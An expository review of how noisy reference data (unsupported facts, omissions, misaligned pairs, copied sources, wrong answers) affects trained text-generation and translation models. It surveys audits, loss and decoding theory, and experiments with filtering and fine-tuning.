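# Noisy reference data in text generation: how it harms trained models, and how far filtering, revision and augmentation repair it

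## What reference data is, where it comes from and what is wrong with it

Reference data is the text that a language model learns to imitate in training. A translation system learns from existing translations, a summariser from existing summaries, and a question-answering model from recorded answers. Many of these texts contain facts that the model could not get from its input, leave facts out, give wrong answers or are in the wrong language. Researchers call such faults noise. Developers can remove the faulty examples (filtering), correct them (revision) or add better ones (augmentation). How well this works depends a good deal on which faults the data contains and how they arose.

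### How a model learns from references

A training example for a text-generation task pairs a source with a reference. The source is the input, such as a German sentence, a table of facts about a restaurant, or a patient's hospital notes. The reference, or target, is the text the model should produce from the source. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the next token in the reference, then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make that token more probable.

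Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, write the source as x and the reference as y. The distribution p_ref(y | x) describes how often the people who wrote the references would produce each text y for a given source x. Training moves the model's distribution, p̂(y | x), towards p_ref(y | x). The usual objective is the log loss, the average of −log p̂(y | x) over the training pairs. It is small when the model gives the references high probability, whether or not they are true.

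Most current models learn in two rounds. The first and by far the larger is pretraining, on general text that comes mostly from the web. It needs no separate source, because each passage serves as the reference for the words that precede it. The second is fine-tuning, which uses examples of particular tasks. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) notes that models that have had both rounds generally beat those designed for summarisation from scratch. Unsupported facts are a fault of fine-tuning pairs, because a fact can only be unsupported relative to a source. Pretraining text suffers more from gibberish, repetition and mislabelled languages. In reinforcement learning, a later kind of training, the model makes its own attempts and a program scores them against a recorded answer, so a wrong recorded answer rewards wrong attempts.

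### Where references come from

Much reference text comes from web crawls. For translation, software has to find pages that are translations of each other and match them sentence by sentence, producing millions of sentence pairs that nobody reads before training. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, point out that the matching is easier for parliamentary proceedings, where debate topics and speaker turns show which paragraphs belong together, than for loosely structured websites. Supposedly multilingual sites are often only partly translated, with menus and copyright notices left in the original language. Programs that identify languages from letter patterns do poorly on short sentences.

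Other references come from paid online workers. The E2E dataset, a widely used collection of 51,426 pairs, matches lists of facts about restaurants with short descriptions. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019) describes how it was collected. Workers earned two US cents for each description and had about 20 seconds to write it. The team did not offer more because earlier studies had found that higher pay does not tend to improve quality and may attract cheats. The instructions told workers to include every fact, but there was no penalty for skipping one. A program rejected texts that were too short, repeated an earlier submission or contained odd characters, but it did not check the facts. Crowd-written data can be more accurate than this. The same paper examined 50 descriptions from each of two smaller restaurant datasets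 and found that 47 in one and all 50 in the other matched their facts completely.

The remaining large source is documents that people wrote for some other purpose. A newspaper headline can serve as a summary of the article's opening sentence, but its writer had the whole article to draw on. Hospital discharge summaries are a harder case. A physician writes one after examining the patient and deciding on follow-up care, and researchers later take it as the reference and the earlier clinical notes as the source. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, stress that a discharge summary both reports what happened and communicates what should happen next, and that the second part may not appear in the earlier notes at all. The problem comes from pairing the summary with those notes, not from any mistake by the physician.

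### The kinds of error

Unsupported content is material in the reference that the source does not back up. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (Adams, Shing and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hospital summary in which a patient receives Robitussin and codeine for a cough. The matching notes mention the cough but neither medicine. Unsupported content produced by a trained model is usually called hallucination, and a text free of it is called faithful.

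A reference can also omit facts that are in its source. One E2E source lists seven facts about a coffee shop named Cotto, but a worker wrote only that it is a cheap, one-star coffee shop near The Portland Arms, leaving out the English food and the riverside location. Another worker put Cotto in the city centre instead of by the riverside, which is a wrong value and arguably both an omission and an invention. Both examples appear in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser, 2019).

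In a misaligned pair, both halves may be good text, but they do not match. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (Signoroni and Rychlý, 2026) examines training data for Lombard, a language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland, and reports the Lombard word "perodegh" paired with the English "Dorothy Garrod". It also reports Romanian car advertisements labelled as Lombard (wrong language) and a string of stray accented letters and symbols paired with an English television listing (garbled text). Some audits, such as *Improving the quality of Web-mined Parallel Corpora of Low-Resource Languages* (2025), use a separate label for untranslated text, where one side copies the other.

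The last class is the wrong answer, such as a worked sum that gives 7 × 8 as 54 or a database query that fetches the wrong rows. These references are false, whereas most unsupported content is not. The patient with the cough, for example, very probably did get Robitussin. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) found that about 30% of the people, places and other entities in the output of summarisation models were hallucinated, but more than half of those were factually correct. A true but unsupported fact is still a problem for training, since the model cannot work it out from the source and can only learn to guess.

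### Random and systematic noise

Noise in any of these classes can be random or systematic, and this distinction matters more for the remedies than the class does. Noise is random when the input does not predict which error occurs, and systematic when errors recur predictably, so that a model can learn them as a rule.

The same type of error can be random or systematic. A hurried worker who forgets the price in one description and the location in the next produces random omissions. But the mismatches in E2E often concern one fact, that the place is a restaurant, which workers left out when the source stated it and added when it did not. Dušek and colleagues suspect this happened because some workers saw icons on a city map instead of a written list, and "restaurant" is hard to draw. Only a fifth of the data was collected this way, so the icons are unlikely to be the whole explanation, but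 a model can learn the pattern whatever its cause.

Wrong answers can also be random or patterned. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) built two sets of faulty mathematics data, one with random integers as answers and the other with a language model's wrong answers to the same problems. Unlike the random integers, a model's mistakes are usually related to the questions, because the same misconception yields the same kind of wrong answer each time. Language mix-ups can be patterned too. In HPLT 3.0, a large web collection, much of the text labelled Lombard turned out to be in Romansh, Ladin or Piedmontese, its close neighbours.

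Nobody has a general figure for how much real noise is systematic, but the evidence leans towards a large share. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports that human labelling errors correlate with the input text, so models may learn them. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) warns that labels from AI models can also introduce systematic bias. Much research on noisy labels nevertheless assumes random flips, which *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) attributes to researchers' still poor understanding of how real annotation errors arise.

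### What audits have found

Several teams have taken samples of well-known datasets and counted the faults.

| Data | Who judged, and how | Result |
|---|---|---|
| E2E restaurant descriptions | Dušek and colleagues read 50 random pairs | 40% omit facts (11 pairs) or add them (9 pairs) |
| Gigaword news headlines | Kang and Hashimoto sorted 300 by hand | 35% need invented facts |
| ParaCrawl, raw German–English web pairs | Khayrallah and Koehn sorted 200 by hand | 23% acceptable, 41% misaligned |
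| MIMIC-III hospital records, "hospital course" sections | Adams and colleagues ran an automatic test on about a million sentences | 59% of sentences unsupported |
| MIMIC-III, whole discharge summaries | Dua and colleagues had a language model judge 33,522 facts from 200 admissions | 81% of facts without identified support |
| NLLB, Lombard–English web pairs | Signoroni and Rychlý had a native speaker read 100 | 1% usable |
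| BIRD, questions with database queries | Zhu and Kang checked 600, one author correcting and another verifying | 62% wrong |

These percentages are not directly comparable. The E2E figure rests on 50 pairs, so sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from roughly 28% to 54%. It also depends on what one expects a description to include. In *The E2E Dataset*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2017) treated the gaps as part of the challenge, because a system would have to learn which facts to mention. Two years later, they called the gaps noise. The ParaCrawl count is, if anything, too lenient, because the pairs counted as acceptable include lines that consist mostly of names, dates and page numbers.

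The two MIMIC-III figures are compatible, although they look contradictory. Adams and colleagues compared each sentence of the hospital-course section with the one to five source sentences that matched it best. A sentence passed if the notes contained all its medical entities (such as diagnoses, medicines and procedures) and if its BERTScore precision, a measure of similarity in meaning, was at least 0.75. A different threshold would give a different percentage. The test can also fail a sentence over a minor detail. For example, "On her right chest tube was removed without complications" counts as unsupported because the notes record the removal but do not mention complications.

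Dua and colleagues split the whole discharge summary, including follow-up plans, into single facts and required the notes to state every meaningful detail of each. Their test was stricter, and the document had more forward-looking content. They used GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to judge whether each fact was supported; five clinicians checked 20 of its decisions and agreed with 19. Among the 114 admissions with complete notes, 14.3% of facts were supported, against 18.8% overall, so cutting some notes to fit a length limit does not seem to explain the low share. The notes did not include laboratory tables or medication orders, which might well have supported some of the remaining facts.

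Measured noise is much lower when the source and reference are more closely matched. *Reverse Probing* (2026) uses 100 summaries in which doctors condensed the hospital-course account for the patient. Two medical experts had marked an average of 2.86 unsupported passages per summary, or about 7% of the text. How noisy discharge summaries appear therefore depends on which text is treated as the source.

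The rate of wrong answers varies just as widely. In contrast to the 62% in BIRD, *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reports few in its audit of OpenMathReasoning, a collection of mathematics problems. A language model screened 38,272 problems and removed 4,471, but only 154 of them mainly because the solution was wrong or missing. It removed 1,623 because the recorded answer was a prose description that a program could not check. The count of 154 may be low partly because a model can overlook errors that a person working through the problem would catch.

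### The measures

BLEU, the standard score in machine translation, measures how far an output shares its wording with a reference. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, it takes the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference (p₁ to p₄) and combines them:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 when the output is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output. Papers usually multiply the BLEU score by 100. On that scale, the German–English neural system that Khayrallah and Koehn trained on clean data scored 27.2.

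BLEU treats the reference as correct, which is a problem when references contain errors. For summaries by Llama-3.3-70B, Dua and colleagues found that BLEU had a correlation of 0.43 with agreement on facts that the notes did not support, but only 0.04 with agreement on facts that the notes did support. A higher BLEU score there is almost no evidence that the model used its source well.

The slot error rate (SER) avoids this by comparing a text with the source. It suits sources that consist of separate facts, or slots:

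SER = (added slots + missing slots + slots with a wrong value) / (slots in the source)

The description that wrongly placed Cotto in the city centre also left out the price, so it has two errors in seven slots and an SER of 2/7, or 29%. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser automated the count with a script that recognises typical phrasings, and obtained an SER of 16.4% for E2E as a whole. This is compatible with the hand count of 40%, which is the share of descriptions with any fault, not the share of slots. The script misjudged something in 39 of a sample of 200 descriptions, but made only two errors in 400 outputs from trained models, whose prose is more uniform.

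Free text such as hospital notes has no slots to count. The entity hallucination rate is the share of entities in a text that have no match in the source. Adams and colleagues accept a match by medical code or by similar wording, so an abbreviation can match the full term. The rate easily detects an unsupported mention of Robitussin, but it doesn't measure whether the source supports what a sentence says about its entities. One of their reference sentences says that social workers followed a patient after a stillbirth. The notes mention the stillbirth, so the sentence has no hallucinated entity, but the notes that best match it don't mention social work.

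The entailment score is meant to catch that kind of error. It is the percentage of output sentences that the source entails, meaning that anyone who accepts the source must also accept the sentence. In practice another model checks each sentence, so the score is only as reliable as that model. Adams and colleagues used one trained on sentence pairs that clinicians had labelled.

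## Why a model trained on faulty references repeats the faults

Training with log loss pushes a model to produce each kind of reference, faulty or not, about as often as the data contains it. How often the errors appear in the model's output depends on whether the same error recurs in the data and on the method used to pick text from the model's probabilities.

### What the log loss rewards

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's distribution p̂ lies from the reference distribution p_ref. Kang and Hashimoto write it as two terms:

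KL(p_ref ‖ p̂) = −E[log p̂(y | x)] + E[log p_ref(y | x)]

E is the average over references drawn from p_ref. The first term is the log loss. Training cannot change the second term, so any reduction in the log loss reduces the KL divergence by the same amount. The divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are identical. If 35% of the reference headlines for a certain kind of article contain an invented fact, then so will 35% of the headlines sampled from a model that reaches this minimum.

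The loss also penalises a model more for giving too little probability to a reference than for giving some to a text that never occurs. Because −log p̂ grows without limit as p̂ approaches zero, a model that gives zero probability to even one reference has an infinite average loss. Very small probabilities also raise the loss. Suppose that one faulty text makes up 1% of the references for some source, and treat all the valid references as a single outcome. A model that gives the faulty text its true share of 1% has an average loss of 0.056 (using natural logarithms). A model that gives it a probability of one in a million has a loss of 0.138, although most users would prefer its output. By contrast, giving 1% of the probability to a text that never occurs adds only 0.01 to the loss. Training therefore favours models that give some probability to every kind of reference, including the invalid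 ones.

Kang and Hashimoto illustrate the consequence with numbers instead of texts. Most of their data points lie around zero and represent valid references, while a smaller group further to the right represents invalid ones. The model is a single Gaussian, or bell curve, which has only one peak. Minimising the log loss makes the curve span both groups and puts its peak near 3, where there is little data, so even the model's most probable output is poor.

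They compare this with a fit that minimises the total variation distance, which reflects how well an ideal classifier could tell the model's outputs from the references. No example can add more than 1 to that measure, so a few bad references have limited influence and the curve stays near zero. (This is the reasoning behind loss truncation, their method of ignoring the references with the highest loss.)

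A large language model is far more flexible than a bell curve and can represent valid and invalid references separately, so it need not produce a blend of the two. But it will still produce invalid references as often as they occur in the training data, and it can match the kind of reference to the source only if something in the source indicates which kind to expect.

References often contain details that the source text doesn't support, as in Kang and Hashimoto's sample of Gigaword headlines. One article opens with the news that Microsoft is unveiling its first new operating system in five years. The headline adds that businesses can get the software on Thursday, but the opening sentence doesn't mention that day. A model can lower its loss on this headline only by giving "Thursday" some probability, and it will then give days some probability in other headlines where they are just as plausible.

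Headlines that needed new facts had an average log loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for those that the source supported. Among headlines with a loss above 40, more than 80% needed new facts. These averages imply that the 35% of headlines with new facts account for about 47% of the total loss, which is the quantity that training minimises. No model could match these headlines without some guessing. The losses are totals over all the tokens in a headline, so differences in length may explain part of the gap.

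### Why repetition matters

A trained model supplies only probabilities, and a separate procedure called decoding turns them into text. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Search instead looks for the most probable complete text. An exact search is usually too slow, so translation systems use beam search, which builds several candidate texts in parallel, token by token, and keeps only the best few at each step. The number it keeps is the beam width.

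In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Ott, Auli and colleagues tested how faithfully sampling and beam search reflect the training data. They chose ten words and replaced every occurrence in the training references with one of two substitutes, in a fixed proportion. Sampling from the trained model reproduced the proportion closely, while beam search exaggerated whichever substitute was more common. Beam search can therefore suppress a rare error, but it can also turn a common one into the usual output.

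A search for a model's most probable sentence can return an error even when errors are rare in the references, because the error only has to be more probable than any single valid sentence. Suppose that 1% of references are copies of the source sentence and the other 99% are spread evenly over N valid translations. Each valid translation then has a probability of 0.99/N, which is lower than the copy's 0.01 once N exceeds 99. A sentence with seven independent two-way choices of wording already has 128 translations. A perfect model of this data would translate such a sentence correctly 99% of the time when sampled, but an exact search would always return the copy.

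If the same 1% were spread over 1,000 different wrong outputs, each would have a probability of 0.00001, and none would be more probable than a correct output until N exceeded 99,000. The effect therefore depends on how often the same wrong output recurs for a given source. Copies of different sentences are different texts, but each sentence has only one exact copy, so all the probability of copying falls on that one output.

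The threshold drops quickly as the number of valid outputs grows. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, consider noise made up of ten equally likely bad outputs. With 20 valid translations, a valid one remains the most probable as long as less than a third of the data is noise. With 2^100 valid outputs, their figure for the possible abstracts of a scientific paper, noise would have to make up less than about 8 × 10⁻³⁰ of the data.

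Scattered errors have the opposite effect. The same paper describes 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling mistake. Samples from a perfect model would contain ten mistakes on average, and only about 1 in 38,000 would contain none. (The paper gives 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but that is the chance that every word is misspelled.) Even so, the most probable story has no mistakes, because at each position the correct spelling is more likely than any misspelling. Searching for the most probable story therefore removes the noise that sampling reproduces.

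Real data contains harmful errors that recur. *Making the Most of your Model* (Yoshida, 2023) reports that 0.39% of the 1.9 million German–English pairs in Europarl, a collection of parliamentary proceedings, match a German text with an empty English one. At that rate, the empty output becomes the single most likely one once a sentence has more than about 255 equally likely translations. Deleting the empty references may not be enough, because others stop almost immediately. For example, one German sentence about song lyrics has the English reference "And". A model could generalise from such cases and produce nothing at all.

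Trained models often rate an empty output highest. Using exact search, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel found that a Chinese–English translation model gave its highest probability to the empty text for 57.7% of source sentences. LLaMA-7B, a general language model from Meta, did so for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. As sentences got longer, the translation model gave the empty output a lower probability but ranked it first more often. This is expected if the number of valid translations grows faster than the probability of the error shrinks. It does not prove that empty references caused the problem, and Yoshida and colleagues allow that imperfect training contributes.

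Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) make a more direct comparison in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*. They added 21,000 mismatched pairs to 160,000 German–English training pairs. In one version, every wrong English sentence was different. In the other, 21 wrong sentences appeared 1,000 times each, with a different German source every time. They then tested both models on 21 German sentences that were not in the training data. The model trained on repeated errors returned a training reference word for word in 8 of the 21 cases. The model trained on varied errors never did, although 7 of its translations were still hallucinations.

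In the English–German direction, word-for-word repeats occurred in only 2 of 21 cases, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The problem would not have been visible in the BLEU score, which on ordinary German–English test sentences was 33.26 with repeated errors, 33.75 with scattered errors and 33.65 with no added noise.

### Copied sentences and wide beams

Researchers had noticed that widening the beam beyond a certain point makes translations worse, even though a wider beam examines more candidates and finds more probable texts. Ott and colleagues traced much of the decline to copied references. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of the training pairs in two standard datasets, English–German and English–French, were copies, meaning that source and reference shared at least half their words. On English–French, 2.6% of the model's translations were copies at a beam width of 1, and 3.5% at a width of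 20.

This happens because a copy is improbable only in its first few words. The model gives a low probability to starting a French translation with the first English word, roughly equal to the share of copies in the data. After about three copied words, each further copied word is almost certain, while a genuine translation keeps losing probability wherever the wording could vary. A narrow beam discards the copy at the first word, but a wide beam keeps it long enough for it to become more probable than the valid translations.

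To confirm the cause, the team took English–German data without copies and replaced a random share of the references with their source sentences. Replacing 1% lowered the BLEU score by 3.3 points at a beam width of 20. Replacing 10% more than halved the score at every width except 1.

The threshold of 99 translations is only a guide, because the models did not match the data perfectly. When copies were rare in training, the models' samples contained too few exact copies. The samples also contained partial copies, which the training data lacked, and exact and partial copies together made up about the right share. The models also spread probability too thinly over possible translations, which lowers the probability of each valid translation and may make it easier for a copy to be more probable than any of them.

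The harm depends heavily on the decoding method. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller and Sennrich, 2021) compares beam search with minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which draws a set of samples and selects the one most similar, on average, to the rest. When about 10% of the training examples were copies of the source sentence, beam search produced copies around 50% of the time and MBR decoding less than 10%. MBR decoding rarely selects a copy because it has little in common with the other samples. Müller and Sennrich acknowledge that the test is artificial, since copies are easy to remove from training data.

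### Why more data does not help

Suppose a team doubles its training set by crawling more websites of the same kind. If 1% of the old pairs were copies, about 1% of the new ones will be too. The copy is still the most likely output when there are more than 99 equally likely translations, because that threshold depends on the share of copies, not their number. A larger dataset brings the model closer to the reference distribution, which includes the error.

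More data helps with scattered errors. In a small dataset, the only reference for a sentence may be wrong, and the model may memorise it. With more examples, correct translations of similar sentences outweigh occasional mistakes, at least for a system that searches for the most probable output.

Adding a model's own output to the data can raise the share of errors. Raunak and colleagues retranslated the training sentences with their German–English models, a common way of producing new references. A detector flagged 41 probable hallucinations in the original references, 120 in the translations by the model trained without added noise, and 688 in those by the model trained with repeated errors. The detector works partly by finding translations shared by several sources, so it detects repeated errors better than scattered ones.

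To find where a fault comes from, Yoshida proposes a thought experiment in which the model has learned the training distribution perfectly and the decoding method is applied to that distribution. If the output is still bad, better training cannot fix it, and only different data or a different decoding method will.

### Hallucinations with other causes

Clean references would not eliminate hallucination, because some cases arise when the input differs from the training data. Müller and Sennrich trained a German–English system on medical text and tested it on other material, including laws and film subtitles. Some of its translations had almost nothing in common with the reference.

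Small changes to a familiar input can have a similar effect. Raunak and colleagues added a common word to the start of training sentences and checked whether the translation changed completely. It did for 51 of the 100 sentences the model had memorised most strongly, but for only 1 of 100 others chosen at random. The gap depends on the measure of memorisation, and with the strictest measure the counts were 8 and 4.

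*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites a proof by Kalai and Vempala that a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often things are true, must hallucinate certain classes of facts at some minimum rate. This holds even when the training data contains no errors.

### Training on facts the model does not know

A reference can be true and well written and still contain a fact that the model did not learn in pretraining. When the source is only a question, the model cannot find the answer there, much as with the headline about Thursday. Many researchers have suspected that fine-tuning on such references teaches a model to make things up.

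Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with PaLM 2-S, a Google model. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model factual questions many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They fine-tuned it on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned.

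The damage came late in training. When the team stopped training early, at the point of best performance, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes through a training set of only unknown facts, accuracy on questions the model used to answer reliably fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8%. With a training set of reliably known facts, it fell only from 98.7% to 98.4%.

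Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in newer models. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak when the training data mixed known and unknown facts, but stayed stable when the data contained only known facts.

A further experiment tested whether the model had learned to guess or the new facts had interfered with old ones. A model learned the countries of invented places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes. If the model were only learning to answer without knowledge, both kinds of name should do similar damage. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the codes lowered it by no more than 4. This is strong evidence that similar names interfere with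 each other. A training method that keeps the model's predictions close to those of an earlier version of itself cut the original 15-point loss to about 2 points.

This experiment counts only wrong answers to questions that the model could answer before, so it leaves open what happens when the model never knew the answer. That case is closer to what people usually mean by making things up. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing it in *Stick to What You Know*. They split the answers in a fine-tuning set into single claims and tested which ones the base model, Qwen 3 4B, could recall consistently. They then trained three versions on sets in which the model knew 100%, 50% or none of the factual claims, with the same number of refusals in each set.

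When asked for biographies of 500 people, the version trained only on known claims declined 214 times, while the other two declined 13 and 4 times. In the biographies they wrote, an automatic fact-checker found support for 51.8% of claims when all the training claims were known, 39.5% when half were and 39.1% when none were. The version trained only on known claims also gave fewer correct facts in total, 2,679 against 4,268 for the version trained on half. The answers in the three training sets differed somewhat in length, and the test covers only one model and one dataset.

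Becker and colleagues conclude that references beyond a model's knowledge encourage it to guess. The fall in refusals supports this conclusion, as does an earlier finding, cited in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), that a fine-tuned model imitates the unfamiliar examples it was trained on when it answers unfamiliar questions. Both explanations may well be right, with interference damaging what the model knew and imitation making it answer questions it knows nothing about.

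The same true reference can be harmless for one model and harmful for another. A larger fine-tuning set does not prevent the harm. When Becker and colleagues trained the model on Tülu 3, a far larger collection than their usual one, without selecting for known claims, 34.4% of the claims in the biographies were supported, against 36.0% with the smaller set.

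## Which errors do most damage in translation and in pretraining text

The most common error in a dataset is often not the most harmful. Misalignment is the main fault in web-crawled translation data, yet a system trained on a corpus in which half the pairs were misaligned lost only about two BLEU points. The system was ruined by a far smaller number of pairs in which the source sentence was copied instead of translated. In pretraining, a model can tolerate a lot of random noise if the noise is distinguishable from real text, but noise made of a few recurring tokens can make the training run fail.

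### Testing one kind of noise at a time

In 2018, Khayrallah and Koehn took a clean German–English corpus of about 83 million tokens per language, made up of parliamentary proceedings, news commentary and EU press releases. They added one type of noisy sentence pair at a time, in amounts equal to 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 100% of the corpus, and trained new systems on each mixture. Every mixture kept all the clean pairs, so any loss of quality had to come from the noisy ones.

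They compared a neural system with an older statistical one. The neural system was a recurrent network, a design that transformers have since replaced. The statistical system stored a large table of phrases and their translations, with counts, and joined phrases into sentences. On clean data, the neural system scored 27.2 BLEU and the statistical system 24.0.

The team created most of the noise artificially so that they knew exactly what each mixture contained. They shuffled one side of the clean corpus to make misaligned pairs, scrambled the word order within sentences, and added French text as wrong-language noise. To imitate untranslated web pages, they paired sentences with copies of themselves. They also tested real noise from raw ParaCrawl web data. The table gives the change in BLEU against the clean baseline.

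| Added pairs | Neural, 5% added | Neural, 20% added | Neural, 100% added | Statistical, 100% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned (shuffled) | −0.7 | −0.9 | −1.9 | −0.6 |
| German source with scrambled words | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.7 | −0.3 |
| English reference with scrambled words | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| French source, English reference | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| German source, French reference | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
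| English copied on both sides | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| German copied on both sides | −9.6 | −21.6 | −24.0 | −2.9 |
| Raw web pairs | +0.2 | −2.5 | −9.9 | +1.2 |

Adding German source sentences copied in place of translations, equal to 5% of the clean corpus, cut the neural system's score from 27.2 to 17.6. At 50% the score was 3.2, and it fell no further at 100%. With 20% added, 60% of the system's outputs were identical to the German source. With 10% added, 57% of outputs, including partial copies, needed fewer edits to match the source than to match the correct translation. During training, the translations first improved and then got worse as the network learned to copy. The statistical system never produced more than one exact copy in a test set of 3,004 sentences.

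### Why copies are worse than mismatches

Shuffled pairs are random noise. Even when they make up half the data, their probability is spread over so many wrong sentences that none is as likely as a good translation. German copies are systematic noise, so all the probability of copying a given sentence falls on one output, as in the copy-noise calculation above.

The statistical system probably avoided this damage because it scores each phrase largely separately. A copied phrase is one more rare entry in its phrase table and, unlike in a neural system, using it once does not make the next copy much more likely.

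A systematic error does little harm, however, if the model can tell from the source when to expect it. English sentences paired with themselves follow the same copying rule, but adding them at the 100% noise level lowered the neural system's score by only 0.3 points. The test sentences were all German, so the system could learn to copy English input and translate German input without conflict. Khayrallah and Koehn also cite work by Currey and colleagues, who added copied target-language text on purpose, together with other machine-made pairs, and improved translation between English and Romanian.

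The French references are a similar case. At the highest noise level, half of all references were in French, but only 6.7% of the system's outputs were. Khayrallah and Koehn attribute this to a difference in subject matter, since the French references came from EU publications and the test sentences from news. In a real crawl, French and English references could come from the same kind of page, and the source text would be less useful for predicting the reference's language. The loss of 2.2 points may therefore understate the harm.

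This also helps to explain the result for raw web data, where the neural system lost 9.9 points and the statistical one gained 1.2. In the team's hand count of 200 raw pairs, 4% were exact copies. Adding as much raw data as clean data would therefore add copies amounting to about 4% of the clean corpus, close to the 5% that lowered the score by 9.6 points when all the copies were German. Some of the web copies were presumably English and harmless, but another 10% of the pairs had non-identical German text on both sides, which would also train the system to output German when given German. Copied and untranslated text could plausibly account for most of the loss, though this estimate is rough because the sample contained only eight exact copies.

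Misaligned pairs were ten times as common as exact copies in that count. *How to Learn in a Noisy World?* (2024) reports that misalignment is also the main fault in later web collections, and that filters can easily catch most wrong-language and non-linguistic text. Misalignment may do more harm than shuffled pairs suggest. Matching software looks for sentences that resemble each other, so real misaligned pairs are probably less random than shuffled ones. A pair that shares names and a topic but differs in one claim is also more likely to mislead a model.

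### Which noise produces which hallucination

BLEU does not capture all of the damage. Raunak and colleagues made four training mixtures, each by adding 21,000 mismatched pairs to 160,000 German–English ones. The two mixtures already described used a new German source for every mismatched pair. The other two repeated the same 21 German sentences 1,000 times each, one with a fixed wrong reference for each sentence and the other with a different wrong reference at every repetition. The team then translated those 21 sentences and sorted the results by hand.

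| German source | Wrong English reference | Result on the 21 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| New every time | New every time | 7 hallucinations, none of them a training reference |
| New every time | One of 21, repeated | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them training references word for word |
| One of 21, repeated | New every time | 16 outputs that repeat the same phrases |
| One of 21, repeated | Fixed for each source | All 21 outputs match the wrong reference |

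The third pattern, in which the model saw 1,000 unrelated references for one source, gave the strangest output. For a German sentence about an unpleasant situation to avoid in future, the model wrote that the US "has been in the past two decades", then that the world "has been in the past". Only 19% of the word pairs in its translations of the 21 sentences were distinct, against 92% for the model trained without added noise. From English to German, 10 of the 21 outputs repeated phrases in this way. With no single answer to learn, the model seems to have fallen back on common phrases.

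The models with repeated sources scored 34.03 and 33.89 on ordinary test sentences, slightly above the 33.65 of the model without added noise. On the 21 affected sentences, measured against correct translations, they scored 0.55 and 0.39, while the model without added noise scored 20.59.

The kind of hallucination can therefore help locate the fault in the training data. Outputs that match a training reference word for word suggest that one wrong reference is paired with many sources, while looping outputs suggest that one source has many conflicting references. This link is tentative because the test used 21 sentences and one small dataset.

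Noise tied to a few source sentences also spread less to new text. The team used their English–German models to translate a million more English sentences. Their detector flagged 7,280 probable hallucinations from the model trained on recurring wrong references and 5,009 from the one trained on mismatches that never recurred, but only 3 and 12 from the models trained on repeated source sentences. Scattered errors may therefore be harmful too, although the team ran no model trained on clean data for comparison. The counts of 3 and 12 may be too low, because the detector misses most looping outputs.

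### Translation with large language models

A large language model has usually learned much about translation in pretraining, so fine-tuning mainly has to show it what the task is. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tests the effect of random misalignment on three models, fine-tuned on English–French pairs with 20%, 30% or 40% of the references replaced by unrelated French sentences. At 40%, Llama-2-7B fell from the 51.95 BLEU it scored with clean references to 50.37, and the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B fell from 44.80 to 42.68. GPT-2, which could barely translate even with clean references, fell from 5.08 to 1.84. Llama-2 did slightly worse at 30% than at 40%, so differences of half a point are probably due to chance.

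Noise harmed the same models much more when they had to label reviews as positive or negative. With 40% of the labels flipped, Qwen2's accuracy dropped from 94.4% to 57.7%, and Llama-2's from 94.1% to 85.1%. The noise was random in both tasks, but a review has only one possible wrong label, so all the errors for that review fall on the same answer. The wrong answer then has a 40% share against 60% for the right one, and a small error in the model's estimate is enough to reverse the result. In translation, errors at the same 40% rate are spread over thousands of unrelated sentences.

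Systematic errors can affect a language model after very few examples. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 32 or 1,024 sentence pairs in which one side had been machine-translated, either as whole sentences or word by word. Word-by-word translation keeps the source's word order and often picks the wrong sense of a word. Both kinds of translation usually lowered quality, but word-by-word references did more harm, and quality could drop with only 32 examples.

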